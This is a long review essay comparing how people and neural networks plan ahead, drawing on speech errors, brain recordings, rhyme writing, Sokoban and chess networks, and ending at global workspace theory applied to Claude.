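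Much of the early evidence came from slips of the tongue. Dell, Nozari and Oppenheim, in *Word Production*, distinguish slips that involve whole words, such as "knee" for "elbow", from slips that involve sounds, such as "lork yibrary" for "York library". Merrill Garrett noticed in the 1970s that when people exchange words, as in "he left it and forgot it behind", the words can be some way apart and usually belong to the same grammatical category. Exchanged sounds usually come from words that are close together and can belong to any category. A word can't turn up too early unless the speaker has already retrieved it, so people seem to have words ready further ahead than sounds.

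People with a word on the tip of their tongue are stuck between these two steps. Italian speakers in this state can often give the gender of a noun whose sound they can't recall.

The main theories differ over how separate the steps are. In Levelt and colleagues' theory, a word's sounds become active only after the speaker has selected its lemma. In Dell's interactive model, activity flows in both directions between meanings, words and sounds. When someone wants to say "cat", its sounds become active and add to the activity of "rat", which is already slightly active because a rat is also an animal. This makes "rat" a more likely slip than "dog", which shares only meaning, or "mat", which shares only sound. Dell and Reich, in *Stages in sentence production*, found that wrongly substituted words often resemble the intended word in both meaning and sound. But people also check words before saying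 them, and they might catch "dog" more easily than "rat", which would produce the same pattern.

Naming times give evidence from speech that goes right. If people see a picture of a sheep with the word "goat" printed on it, they take longer to say "sheep" than if the printed word is "chair". Levelt and colleagues explain this by competition. At each moment, the chance of selecting a word is its share of the total activity:

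P(sheep) = activity of "sheep" / summed activity of all candidate words

Suppose "sheep" has an activity of 6, and "goat" and "llama" have 2 each. The chance of selecting "sheep" is then 0.6 per time step, and the average wait is 1.7 steps. If the printed word raises "goat" to 4, the chance falls to 0.5 and the wait rises to 2 steps. But Dell and colleagues describe results that don't fit. For example, rare distractor words slow people down more than common ones, although common words should be the stronger competitors.

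Words can also become active without being said. In an experiment by Peterson and Savoy, people named pictures, but on some trials they read out a printed word instead. When the word appeared 150 milliseconds after a picture of a couch, people were quicker to read "soda", which sounds like "sofa", even though nearly all of them called the object a couch, so the sounds of "sofa" must also have been active. Finding a word active in someone's brain before they speak would therefore not show that they had decided to say it. Similarly, Claude had both "rabbit" and "habit" active before writing its line.

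### Messages, verbs and the next noun

Griffin and Bock (2000), in *What the eyes say about speaking*, tracked people's eyes while they described pictures of simple events, to find out when speakers prepare each word. The speakers' first eye movements resembled those of people who only had to understand the event, so they apparently worked out who was doing what before choosing a subject for the sentence. They then looked at things in the order they mentioned them, starting to look at each one less than a second before naming it.

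*Viewing and naming objects* reports that people who had to say phrases such as "scooter and hat" looked longer at objects with rarer names. This difference disappeared when they only had to categorise the objects. The researchers conclude that people look at the next object once they have retrieved the sound of the current one's name.

These results favour Wundt on the message and Paul on the words. But the picture stayed in view, so speakers had little reason to hold later words in memory. They may also have recognised objects in their peripheral vision and started preparing the names before looking directly at them. And a picture supplies most of the message, which speakers in conversation have to think up themselves. Konopka (2025) points out in *Scope of Message Planning* that it is unclear how much of a message people usually prepare before they start forming a sentence.

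How far ahead people plan also depends on how much time they have. Ferreira and Swets (2002) had people solve sums such as 21 + 4 and answer in forms such as "25" or "the answer is 25". According to *Planning to be incremental*, people started later when the sum was harder but took no longer to say the answer, so they had apparently worked it out before they started speaking. Under pressure to speak quickly, they still started later on harder sums, but they also took longer to say the answer. This suggests that they were still calculating while they said "the answer is", though their accuracy did not fall.

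In Hanna and Ameisen's terms, this is good evidence for forward planning but no evidence for backward planning, because the words "the answer is" are the same whatever the answer. A better test of backward planning needs a late word that affects earlier ones. Verbs often do this. For example, a speaker who chooses "frighten" over "fear" has to make a different person the subject, which comes before the verb.

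*Word Order and Voice Influence the Timing of Verb Planning in German* reviews early experiments by Lindsley, in which English speakers took longer to begin a sentence with a subject and a verb than to name the subject alone. They must have done some work on the verb before saying the subject. *The Role of Verbs in Sentence Production* goes further and concludes that people can't plan a sentence without access to its verb. *Lexical Planning in Sentence Production Is Highly Incremental*, a study of brain responses, comes closer to Paul's view and concludes that people plan their words a little at a time.

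Japanese may help reconcile these findings because its verbs come last. Momma, Slevc and Phillips (2016) showed Japanese speakers distractor words related in meaning to the verb they were about to use. The distractors delayed speakers who were about to say an object and a verb, but not those about to say a subject and a verb. So speakers seem to select a verb early when the noun they are about to say depends closely on it, and later otherwise. Momma (2021) reports evidence of similar selectivity over longer distances. In a question such as "Who do you think the dog chased?", "who" is the object of "chased", and speakers seem to plan part of the later clause before they start speaking.

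English speakers also have to choose between "a" and "an", which is difficult for small models. *Planning and production of grammatical and lexical verbs in multi-word messages* proposes that speakers hold back a grammatical word until they have at least partly retrieved the content word it depends on. This fits well with a slip recorded by Victoria Fromkin, in which someone who meant to say "a current argument" said "an arrent curgument". The speaker said "an", which fits "arrent" and not "current", so they must have settled the form of the article after the sounds had changed places.

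### Recordings of upcoming words

Indefrey and Levelt (2004), in *The spatial and temporal signatures of word production components*, combined 82 imaging experiments to estimate where and when each stage of word production happens in the brain. In a later version of this timetable, described in *Presurgical Language Mapping*, each step in naming a picture takes roughly 100 milliseconds. *The cortical dynamics of speaking* questions whether the steps follow a strict sequence, and *Early Parallel Activation of Semantics and Phonology in Picture Naming* argues from MEG that meaning and sound become active together. But *Electrophysiology*, a textbook chapter, describes single-trial recordings in which activity overlapped much less in parts of the temporal lobe involved in word production than in sensory regions.

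Recordings from individual neurons show some of the later steps. Khanna, Muñoz and colleagues (2024), in *Single-neuronal elements of speech production in humans*, recorded 272 neurons in the left prefrontal cortex of five patients who were awake while surgeons implanted electrodes for deep brain stimulation. The patients said 4,263 words. In the half-second before a word, 47% of the neurons carried information about its sounds. A decoder using the whole group of neurons predicted the upcoming sounds with a score of 0.75, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Some neurons responded to a particular syllable but not to the same sounds in another order.

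Khanna and colleagues could best decode prefixes and suffixes about 405 milliseconds before the patient began the word, individual sounds at 195 milliseconds and syllables at 70. Levelt and colleagues had predicted this order. These times are when decoding peaked, not when the information first appeared, and the estimate for syllables is uncertain by about 60 milliseconds. Khanna and colleagues did not test how people find a word's meaning or put words in order, so their results are about preparing a word, not a sentence.

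To study longer stretches of language, Zhang, Lévy and colleagues (2025), in *From Thought to Action*, recorded MEG or EEG while 35 skilled typists typed Spanish sentences. Typing uses muscles far from the sensors, and the researchers hid the typed text from the typists. They trained linear decoders to recover letters, syllables, words and context from the MEG signal. They represented context with vectors from the language model GPT-2, which combine a word with the words before it.

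Before each word, context became decodable first, followed by the word, its syllables and its letters. After the word, they faded in the opposite order. At every level, the signal lasted much longer than the typing itself:

| Unit | Average time to type it | When the decoder could detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Letter | 103 ms | From 480 ms before to 640 ms after |
| Syllable | 297 ms | From 480 ms before to 900 ms after |
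| Word | 799 ms | From 1.5 s before to 1.4 s after |

Signals for successive items therefore overlapped, and the researchers could decode up to five letters at once. To find out why the letters don't get mixed up, they trained decoders at one moment and tested them at others. A letter was decodable for 1.1 seconds, but each decoder worked for only about 280 milliseconds. The activity pattern for each letter kept changing as the letter approached and passed, so letters at different distances had different patterns. Zhang and colleagues compare this with positional embeddings, which mark each token's place in the input to a transformer.

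The typists, though, were recalling sentences rather than composing them. They had just read each sentence and held it in memory for a second and a half, so they already knew any word that was decodable 1.5 seconds early. Some of the early signal for context may also come from words they had just typed, because GPT-2's vector for a word also reflects the words before it.

Krasa, Kunz and colleagues (2026), in *Premotor cortex uses a compositional neural geometry to plan words*, found a limit to this kind of preparation. Their two participants had lost clear speech to ALS, a disease of the motor neurons, and had electrodes in the premotor cortex, which prepares movements. They heard a nonsense word such as "KahNahSHahs", waited for a signal, and tried to say it. Before the signal, the researchers could decode all three of the consonants they varied. Much of the activity was close to a sum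 with one term for each consonant:

y = p₁β₁ + p₂β₂ + p₃β₃

Here y is the predicted activity, pᵢ specifies the consonant in position i, and βᵢ contains the activity each consonant contributes there. With four consonants and three positions, this needs 12 patterns, whereas a separate pattern for every possible word would require 64. In one participant's premotor cortex, the sum accounted for 57% of the variation between average responses to different words, and 13% on single trials. People could use such a code to prepare a word they had never said.

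The same participant then prepared sequences of three real words, such as "clouds vanish abruptly". Before the signal to speak, decoders could identify the first word (with a score of 0.75) but were near chance for the second (0.55) and third (0.48). The number of sounds alone does not explain this limit, because when the participant prepared four nonsense syllables, the last two were decodable if the four formed one word but much less so if they formed two. Krasa and colleagues acknowledge that a person whose disease forces long pauses between words may plan less far ahead than others. Other brain regions may prepare several words at once.

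There is some evidence that parts of the brain represent a later word while the person is still saying earlier ones. In *Decoding words during sentence production*, Morgan, Devinsky and colleagues (2025) recorded activity from the surface of ten patients' brains. They trained decoders on recordings of the patients naming six cartoon characters, then applied them to recordings of the patients describing scenes with two of those characters. In active sentences such as "Dracula is hitting Frankenstein", each name was decodable around the time the patient said it. In passive sentences such as "Frankenstein is being hit by Dracula", both names were decodable throughout. This difference came mainly from two prefrontal areas, one of which represented the subject more strongly and the other the second noun. Activity in the sensorimotor cortex followed the order of speech in both kinds of sentence.

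The picture alone can't explain why the brain represented both nouns at once, because patients described the same kinds of scene with active-voice sentences. But they used only six nouns, and a question such as "Who was poked by whom?" had already prompted them to use the passive. The early brain activity for the second noun could reflect the effort of keeping two characters in unusual roles, rather than a word choice that shaped the start of the sentence.

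Together, the recordings agree with the slips that Garrett studied. People seem to hold words ready across much of a sentence but prepare sounds and movements roughly a word at a time. The evidence for the longer range is weaker because it comes from sentences that people had memorised or that an experimenter had largely determined. Testing it properly would require recordings of unprepared conversation.

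### Writing towards a rhyme

Knowing how a word ends doesn't help people start saying it. In experiments by Antje Meyer, people learned pairs of words, then said the second word when they saw the first. They started speaking sooner if all the answers in a set shared a first syllable, but not if they rhymed, like "deed", "feed" and "seed". People apparently assemble a word's sounds from the beginning. So a poet who knows that a line must end in "-ake" still has to find a word, whereas steering a language model towards a rhyme raises the scores of many suitable words at once.

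In *Human versus artificial creativity*, Holyoak (2025), a psychologist who also writes poetry, describes how he wrote an 18-line poem over three and a half months. A line about searching through ashes, from a television series, prompted the poem two months after his own house burned down. Within minutes he had the title, "The Sifter", and knew he wanted to write about memory in old age. He then made little progress for three months, mainly because he couldn't decide on a form.

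Some of Holyoak's rhymes shaped the words before them. He wanted to end a stanza with "sifter" and needed an earlier line to rhyme with it. He rejected "drifter" as too obvious and settled on "laughter", a near rhyme. In another stanza, he looked in a rhyming dictionary for a match for "rake" and found "flake", which gave him the image of "last year's first snowflake", something beautiful that could not have survived. He had not been thinking about snow, and it never snows where he lives, so the search for a rhyme supplied part of the poem's meaning.

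When Holyoak gave GPT-5 the same prompt, it began writing its own 18-line poem after about 15 seconds and finished a few seconds later. He explains its rhymes by citing the planning features that Lindsey and colleagues found in Claude 3.5 Haiku. But he had no evidence about GPT-5's internal activity, and models differ in where they store a rhyme. His account of his own writing covers only one poem and relies on introspection and notes he made after finishing. It shows that a poet can choose a late word first and write towards it, but not how often poets do this.

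Researchers have learned little about rhyme itself from brain imaging. In *Neural Correlates of Lyrical Improvisation* (2012), Siyuan Liu and colleagues used fMRI to scan freestyle rappers. Compared with performing memorised lyrics, improvising raised activity in the medial prefrontal cortex and lowered it in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, an area associated with deliberate control. In a later study of people composing poems, the same group found that control regions were less active during drafting and more active again during revision. But fMRI is too slow to show whether rappers have the last word of a line in mind when they start it. Researchers could test this with faster recordings if they had rappers improvise lines to a given rhyme and had already learned to decode a few of the likely words.

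### Do people and models plan words in the same way?

People and small models make different errors with "a" and "an". Small models tend to write "a" where the noun needs "an", whereas a person who said "an arrent curgument" for "a current argument" used the article that fit the mistaken word. People also say later sounds too early, as in "taddle tennis" for "paddle tennis". The nearest parallel in models is the string of early rhymes in Qwen-3, but Hanna and Ameisen induced those. Researchers have not yet compared the natural errors of people and models on the same sentences.

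People and language models both pass the intermediate test, since information about a later word can often be decoded before the word appears. But the human evidence is weakest here because it comes only from decoding brain recordings, and decoding was a poor guide to what controlled the choice of animal in Hanna and Ameisen's story experiment. A word that can be decoded from a typist's brain activity 1.5 seconds before it is typed might be affecting the words before it, or it might only be stored until then.

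The closest human equivalent of the intervention test is a distractor word, which people see or hear while preparing to speak. It targets particular content, but it acts from outside the brain and mostly changes when people speak, whereas steering a model changes which words it produces.

Any system that reliably produces "an accountant", or makes the right person the subject of "frighten", must have some information about the later word early on. The grammar of the sentence requires this, so the similarity between people and models is little evidence that they use the same algorithm. People and at least some models commit early to something that constrains their later words. People often commit to a message before choosing many of the words, whereas experiments on models have mostly looked for commitment to a particular word or sound. People can also delay speaking when a sum is hard, but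 a model that answers directly can't delay its first token in this way, because it has a fixed number of layers.

Motor preparation has no obvious counterpart in a language model. A model has nothing left to do once it has picked a token, but a speaker who has picked a word must still prepare to move the tongue and lips, without moving them too soon. Khanna and colleagues found that the main patterns of brain activity before speech accounted for 98% of the variation at that stage but only 12% during speech, which may be how the brain keeps preparation separate from movement. Motor preparation can also fail on its own. *Spike-phase coupling of subthalamic neurons to posterior perisylvian cortex* reports that patients repeating syllables made errors when the interaction between the cortex and the subthalamic nucleus, a small structure deep in the brain, came late.

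People also check what they are about to say. *Prediction and Production of Simple Mathematical Equations* summarises Levelt's account, in which speakers monitor the concepts and sounds they have planned as well as the speech they hear themselves produce. A language model's later layers might suppress a bad candidate word, but evidence that the model has planned a word doesn't show that it has checked that word. To test for checking, an experiment would have to insert an unsuitable word into the model's plan and see whether the model rejects it before writing it.

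Revision is different because it changes words that already exist. Holyoak could discard "drifter" and rewrite the lines around "sifter", while a model writing a couplet token by token can't change a word once it has written it. With a chain of thought, though, it can write a draft and replace it. A fairer comparison with Holyoak's three and a half months would let the model revise too, and track which rhymes it tries and rejects and how the lines before them change.

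## How do people, and networks that play games, plan a sequence of actions?

Holyoak compared two ways of continuing his poem when he dropped "drifter" in favour of "laughter". A writer who committed to the first rhyme that came to mind and wrote towards it would still meet Hanna and Ameisen's two conditions for planning. Researchers who study the planning of actions usually ask for more. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) require a system to form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and let them influence what it does. Hanna and Ameisen's definition doesn't require evaluation, which is also the hardest of the three to establish, because a system can often choose well without predicting anything.

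### Planning, habit and stored predictions

A planner uses a model of the world to work out where each action would lead and how good the result would be. A habit depends only on how well an action has turned out before. *Models of morality* describes planning as a search through a decision tree, which takes the current situation into account but can become unmanageable as the branches multiply. Acting from habit takes little computation, but it can mean repeating an action that no longer works.

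The successor representation lies between the two. It stores, for each situation, how often one can expect to visit every other situation afterwards. *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* gives the value of a situation s as, in essence,

V(s) = Σ M(s, s′) R(s′)

Here M(s, s′) is the expected number of future visits to s′ after starting in s, with later visits counting for less. R(s′) is the reward in s′, and the sum runs over every situation s′. Someone who uses this method knows where they are likely to end up but doesn't simulate the steps that lead there.

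A small example shows how the three differ. Someone stands in a hall between two rooms. The left room contains boxes 1 and 2, the right room contains boxes 3 and 4, and the person may open only one box. Box 1 holds 10 coins, box 3 holds 6, and the others are empty. With practice, the person learns to open box 1 after going left and box 3 after going right.

A person using habit then stores 10 for "left" and 6 for "right". A person using the successor representation stores that "left" leads to box 1 and "right" to box 3, and looks up the coins separately. A person who plans knows which boxes are in each room and what they hold, and works out the best choice in each room. Now suppose something changes, and the person finds out by visiting the rooms directly, without choosing again in the hall.

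| Change | Habit | Successor representation | Planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Left 10, right 6: goes left | Left 10, right 6: goes left | Left 10, right 6: goes left |
| Boxes 1 and 3 swap contents | Left 10, right 6: goes left | Left 6, right 10: goes right | Left 6, right 10: goes right |
| Boxes 1 and 2 swap contents | Left 10, right 6: goes left | Left 0, right 6: goes right | Left 10, right 6: goes left |
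| The two rooms swap boxes | Left 10, right 6: goes left | Left 10, right 6: goes left | Left 6, right 10: goes right |

The successor representation still works after the first change because only the rewards are different and, as *Reward Bases* explains, anyone who has stored M can recompute every value at once. The successor representation fails after the second change because M is calculated as if the person will keep opening box 1, and after the third because M still describes the old layout. Habit leads to the right choice after the second change only by luck.

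*Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* describes a task in which people see two sequences of three pictures, each followed by a reward. They then see the sequences again from the second picture on, with either the rewards swapped or the third pictures swapped, which changes the transitions. Finally, they choose between the two starting pictures. A pure planner should handle both swaps equally well. *Rigid reduced successor representation as a potential mechanism for addiction* reports that earlier experiments showed people have difficulty when the transitions change, as the successor representation predicts. Some of what looks like planning in people may therefore come from stored predictions.

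### How far people look, and where they stop

Two options at each of ten steps give 1,024 sequences, so people have to leave most of a large decision tree unexplored. Huys, Eshel and colleagues (2012), in *Bonsai Trees in Your Head*, found that people prune the tree by working through a sequence in their heads only until they come to a large loss.

In the example with the boxes, suppose that entering the left room costs 12 coins and that box 1 now holds 30. Going left is worth 18 coins and going right is worth 6, but a person who stops at the loss never counts the 30 and so goes right. Disliking losses would not have the same effect, because someone who felt the loss of 12 coins as a loss of 20 would still value going left at 10 coins and choose it.

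Huys and colleagues found pruning that such loss aversion did not explain, and it persisted even when it left people much worse off. They call it Pavlovian because large losses triggered it like a reflex. One proposal links the reflex to serotonin, but *A comparison of ‘pruning’ during multi-step planning in depressed and healthy individuals* could not test this directly because it included no neurochemical measurements.

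Van Opheusden and colleagues reported in 2023 that people looked further ahead as they became more expert at a version of four-in-a-row. The researchers inferred how far ahead players looked by fitting a model of search to their moves.

*People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* uses a closely related model to represent expert play. The model picks a promising position, scores the result of every legal move from it, and passes the scores back to the moves that led to that position. It then picks another position and repeats the process. With the average setting estimated from people who had played for hours, it does this 636 times and searches about five moves ahead. For games that people have never played, the paper proposes a much shallower kind of simulation.

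Such estimates of depth depend on the model being roughly right. *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving* instead uses problems that require a set depth of planning. People trace a path through a grid to collect all the "gems" without passing through any point twice. In some grids they can head for the nearest gem each time, but in others this leads to a dead end, and they have to plan as many as eight gems ahead.

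Experts may also search more selectively. *Planning, Cognitive Reflection, Inter-Temporal Choice, and Risky Choice in Chess Players* describes how chess players think of candidate moves, imagine the opponent's replies and their own answers, and judge the resulting positions. It also describes a theory that experts remember many typical arrangements of pieces and the moves that suit them. Recognising a good candidate saves a player from examining the bad ones, which may be why expert players seem to consider far fewer positions than chess programs do. *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation* reports that players spend more time on a move when further thought is more valuable.

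### Hippocampal sequences before a choice

Many cells in a rodent's hippocampus fire when the animal is in a particular place. By recording many of these cells at once, researchers can decode which place the hippocampus represents, even when the animal is somewhere else. *Recurrent Spiking Networks Solve Planning Tasks* describes an experiment in which researchers recorded 250 hippocampal neurons at once in rats that alternated between a known home location and a reward hidden at one of 36 places. While a rat rested before going home, its hippocampus could run through a sequence of places leading from its current position to the remembered goal. This sequence traced a route the rat could take next, whereas the mice that Barron and colleagues studied linked a sound to a reward while resting.

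In *Distinct replay signatures for prospective decision-making and memory preservation*, Wimmer, Liu and colleagues (2023) found that before people made a choice, rapid replay of possible future paths was stronger when planning was more useful. After people learned the outcome, replay favoured paths they had visited less in the recent past, which might help preserve those memories. So replay isn't always planning, and interpreting it requires looking at both its timing and its content. These findings are correlational, and detecting replay from outside the head is prone to error.

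If replay helps with planning, the brain also needs a way to decide when to use it. Jensen, Hennequin and Mattar (2024), in *A recurrent network model of planning explains hippocampal replay and human behavior*, built a network that has to make this decision. In a maze with a hidden goal, the network could either take a step, which took 400 milliseconds, or imagine a sequence of up to eight steps, called a rollout, which took 120 milliseconds. After a rollout, the network received the imagined steps as input, along with a prediction of whether they reached the goal. Each maze lasted 20 seconds, so rollouts left less time for collecting rewards.

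The network became more likely to take the first imagined step after a rollout that reached the goal, and less likely after one that didn't. Forcing the network to do more rollouts shortened its route to the goal. This benefit was much weaker when the researchers withheld the rollouts' results, so extra processing time alone doesn't explain the improvement.

Jensen and colleagues compared the network with 94 people who did the same task online. People thought longer, and the network did more rollouts, when they were far from the goal and at the start of a new route. Across individual steps, the network's tendency to do a rollout correlated with people's thinking time (r = 0.186), but this accounts for only about 3% of the variation. Distance to the goal alone had a stronger correlation (r = 0.272). After controlling for distance, the network's correlation fell to 0.070, still more than chance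 would produce. The network offers a reason why people think longer in some places than in others, but it predicts the length of individual pauses poorly.

The researchers also reanalysed recordings from rats in a maze whose walls and home location changed between sessions. The rats' replays avoided the current walls and passed through the goal more often than chance would predict. When a replay reached the goal, the rat's next step was more likely to match the first step of the replay. This did not happen on trials where the rat didn't know where the reward was.

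A rat that already intended to go the right way might replay that route without the replay affecting its choice. Jensen and colleagues therefore looked at series of replays during which the rat stayed still. Later replays in a series reached the goal more often than the first, as expected if each replay improves the next. But perhaps the rats stopped replaying once they had found a good route. To show that replay affects the choice, an experimenter would have to interrupt or alter the replay.

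The resemblance between rollouts and replay is also partly built in, because the researchers designed rollouts as sequences of places that the network simulates without moving. The network learned for itself when to use rollouts and how to respond to the results.

### Several future steps at once in prefrontal cortex

Replay represents one place after another, but neurons in the prefrontal cortex appear to hold several steps of a plan at the same time. *The amygdala and the pursuit of future rewards* reviews earlier work showing that some of these neurons represent the general form of a plan. Monkeys had to push, turn or pull a lever in various orders, and before they moved, the neurons' activity differed between sequences that repeated one action and sequences that alternated between two.

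More recent recordings from mice and monkeys carrying out remembered sequences show that each step has a separate group of neurons, and that these groups are all active at the same time. *Inferential planning in the frontal cortex* models planning with fixed slots for the first, second and third steps. It suggests that the contents move from slot to slot during execution, so the brain can always read the current action from the same place.

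Jensen, Doohan and colleagues (2026), in *A mechanistic theory of planning in prefrontal cortex*, explain how such a code could find a plan as well as store one. Each neuron in their model stands for a place at a certain number of steps from now, such as "at the door in three steps". Two neurons excite each other if their times are one step apart and one place leads to the other in a single step. Neurons for different places at the same step inhibit each other. The network receives the current location and the reward expected at each place and time, and its activity settles into one connected path. If two routes are equally good, the network represents both at first, and then one suppresses the other.

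This network, called a spacetime attractor, can reach a moving goal because it represents both where it will be and when. A successor representation adds up visits regardless of when they happen, so it can't reach a moving goal, although it can handle one that changes only between trials. In the same tests, a habit learner succeeded only when the goal never moved.

The researchers then trained ordinary recurrent networks to produce only the next action. When the rewards varied from place to place and from moment to moment, the networks developed the same organisation. The connections between neighbouring time steps closely matched the map of the environment (a correlation of 0.91, compared with 0.72 for other environments). Networks trained on easier tasks did not reliably develop this organisation. So a network may need this kind of plan only when the problem is too hard for methods that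 use less computation.

The spacetime attractor remains a theory of the brain, since the recordings that inspired it come from animals that were remembering sequences and didn't have to work out a route. Experimenters could test it in animals by activating the neurons that represent a certain place three steps ahead, which should make the animal more likely to go there three steps later. That would be the closest equivalent in a brain to swapping Texas for California in a language model.

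Evidence from people is less detailed. Alejandro, Ikink and colleagues (2026), in *Dorsomedial prefrontal cortex links abstract planning to motor execution*, used fMRI to follow a plan from preparation to action. During planning, activity in the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex first reflected what people saw and then, increasingly, the abstract structure of the task. The abstract code carried over into execution regardless of the particular pictures and movements. This links the plan to the action, but it doesn't show whether people had considered other plans.

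### Routes that compete in a Sokoban network

In the puzzle game Sokoban, a player pushes boxes around a grid of walls until each one is on a target. The player can't pull boxes, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. Bush and colleagues studied a network that had learned the game from rewards alone, without being given a model of the game or a search procedure. The network runs its three layers three times before each move and carries its internal state over from one move to the next.

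The researchers trained probes to decode, from the network's activity for each square, the direction from which the player would next step onto it and the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. The decoded directions formed routes from boxes to targets. The network built several routes at a time, extending them forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. In some levels, it first extended an obvious route that turned out to be blocked, then replaced it with a longer one.

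To test whether these plans controlled behaviour, the researchers built levels with a short route and a long one. They added the probe's direction for "never" along the short route and a direction that pointed down the long one. With this change in the last layer, the player took the long route in 98.8% of cases and pushed a box along the long route in 80.6%. Directions from untrained probes succeeded in 28% and 4% of cases, respectively.

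When the researchers made the player stand still for the first five moves, the decoded plan also became more accurate over the extra rounds of processing. During training, the network began to benefit from such pauses at about the time its plans became clearly decodable.

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of the mechanism in a network of the same design. This network solved 4.7% more levels when it processed the opening position ten times before moving. They found that certain channels of its internal state represent directions of movement. For example, high activity in the "right" channel at a square means that a box there will move right. Erasing what 59 of these channels carried over from earlier moves reduced the share of levels solved by 58%, compared with 11% for 37 channels of other kinds.

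The weights between these channels extend a route one square at a time. Walls and other obstacles produce negative activity, which travels back along the route through the same connections and erases it, so another route can replace it. Where two routes leave the same square in different directions, each inhibits the other until only the stronger one stays active. When the researchers cut the inhibitory connections, both routes stayed active.

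This is a limited kind of evaluation. The activity along a route depends on whether the route works but doesn't represent its length, even though each move slightly reduces the player's reward. The network usually prefers a short route because its two ends meet sooner. Taufeeque and colleagues exploited this to make the network choose the longer of two routes, whereas a planner that added up the lost reward would have chosen the shorter one.

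### Look-ahead in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero, the strongest chess engine based on a neural network, normally combines its network with an explicit search through possible continuations. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network without this search. The network is a transformer with 15 layers that treats each of the 64 squares as a token. It processes a position once and outputs a probability for every legal move.

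The researchers chose about 22,500 puzzles that the network solved but a weaker version didn't. A probe on the network predicted the third move of a puzzle, which is the player's next move after the opponent's reply, with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on an untrained network.

To test whether the network used this information, the researchers replaced the activity at one square with activity from a slightly altered position. At layer 10, replacing the activity at the square where the third move would land typically reduced the odds of the right first move by a factor of about 6.5, which would lower a 50% probability to 13%. The most influential of the unrelated squares reduced the odds by a factor of about 1.7. A single attention head carried much of this information back to the square of the first move. The network therefore uses a later move to choose its current one, at least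 in difficult positions.

Jenner and colleagues did not test whether the chess network compares several lines of play. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) tested this on 609 puzzles in which the network was almost evenly split between two good first moves. Disrupting the third move of one line often made the network more likely to start the other, as a planner should when one option's future gets worse. Cruz also found weak effects of moves as far ahead as the seventh, involving some of the same attention heads.

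Probes could decode the opponent's moves, but replacing activity at their squares had no significant direct effect. This is puzzling, because a tree search needs the opponent's replies to determine whether a line works. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the replies may be too obvious in these puzzles to matter, or that removing the opponent's best reply leaves the first move looking just as good. Cruz acknowledges that the results can't distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching. Training encourages such pattern matching, because the network learns to predict the outcome of an explicit search without having to run the search itself.

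In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) traced the features behind competing moves in a newer Leela network. The top two moves in a position shared on average only 7% of their most important features, so the network seems to process them largely in parallel. In one position, White could checkmate immediately with the queen, but the network gave this move a probability of 29% and a pawn capture 36%. When the researchers switched off a feature that detected White's own pawn in front of the king, the probability of the checkmating move rose to 91%. A player who followed the queen move to its end would have had no reason to think about that pawn.

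Even when look-ahead succeeds, the network may not play the right move. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, read off the move that Leela would make if it stopped after each layer. In 8,648 difficult puzzles, the move read from some middle layer was right but the final output was wrong. The signs of look-ahead that Jenner and colleagues had found were present in these puzzles too.

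About 87% of the puzzles involved a sacrifice, and the network usually played a quiet move instead. Its late layers gave more weight to safety than the earlier ones did. When the researchers reduced the weight that layer 13 gave to the opponent's threats, the network solved 71.7% of the puzzles it had got wrong. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same change led the network to solve 519 more but fail 129 it had solved before, so giving weight to those threats sometimes helps.

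This looks like human pruning, since both people and the network reject options that begin with a loss. But the people in the study by Huys and colleagues stopped evaluating a sequence when they reached the loss, whereas the network found the winning continuation after the sacrifice and then overrode it. The error test alone would have been misleading here, because the same error can have different causes.

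Leela's second output, which estimates who is winning, could have been used to correct most of these errors. When Sandmann and colleagues applied it to the positions after each move, in 97% of the puzzles it rated the right move above the one Leela had chosen. Explicit search uses such comparisons, but the network alone chooses a move without running again on the resulting positions.

### Which networks compare alternatives?

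The Sokoban network is the best example of planning that a network learned without help. It represents more than one route, drops those that turn out to be blocked, and follows a different route when researchers alter the plan. Neither a habit nor a fixed prediction of where the boxes usually go would explain this. People also compare alternatives, though they may do so one sequence at a time, and they can add up gains and losses in a way the Sokoban network doesn't.

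The network with rollouts also evaluates alternatives, but its designers gave it the means to do so, so it is better evidence for how replay could guide a choice than for what training alone produces. The chess network clearly looks ahead, and Cruz's results suggest that it compares continuations. But the missed checkmate and the rejected sacrifices show that its choice can depend on general preferences even when it has the information to choose better.

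Committing to a rhyme word is weaker evidence of search than any of these. When researchers suppressed "rabbit" in the rabbit couplet, Claude could use "habit" instead. A planner would do this, but so would a model that ranks rhyming words by how well they fit the first line and picks the top one. Nobody has shown that the model predicts what kind of line each word would require, or that it chooses between the words on that basis.

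In Sokoban, a wall makes the network abandon a route. Researchers could test a language model in a similar way by instructing it to begin its second line with words that make its preferred rhyme hard to reach but leave another rhyme easy. If the model evaluates its candidates, the features for the preferred rhyme should weaken and those for the alternative should strengthen before it writes the first word of the line. If it only ranks them by their fit with the first line, the features for the preferred rhyme should stay strongest until the model has written enough of the line that the rhyme no longer fits.

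## Do models have something like the brain's global workspace?

A system that compares two rhymes, or finds the capital of a state it has just identified, has to make the result of one computation available to another. Global workspace theory tries to explain how the brain does this and why people are conscious of only some of what their brains compute. In 2026, researchers at Anthropic reported that Claude has something similar. Their evidence includes swaps like the one from Texas to California on dozens of two-hop questions, so it is relevant to recall and planning whether or not the comparison with consciousness is correct.

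### The theory and its signatures

The psychologist Bernard Baars proposed in 1988 that the brain contains many specialised processors, for functions such as vision, language and movement, which work in parallel and largely in isolation. In his theory, information becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace that all the processors can read. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, describe the neuronal version of the theory, which they developed with Jean-Pierre Changeux. In this version, the workspace is a network of neurons with long axons, found across the brain but most densely in the prefrontal, parietal and high-level temporal cortex. The network amplifies one representation, keeps it active and sends it to the rest of the cortex.

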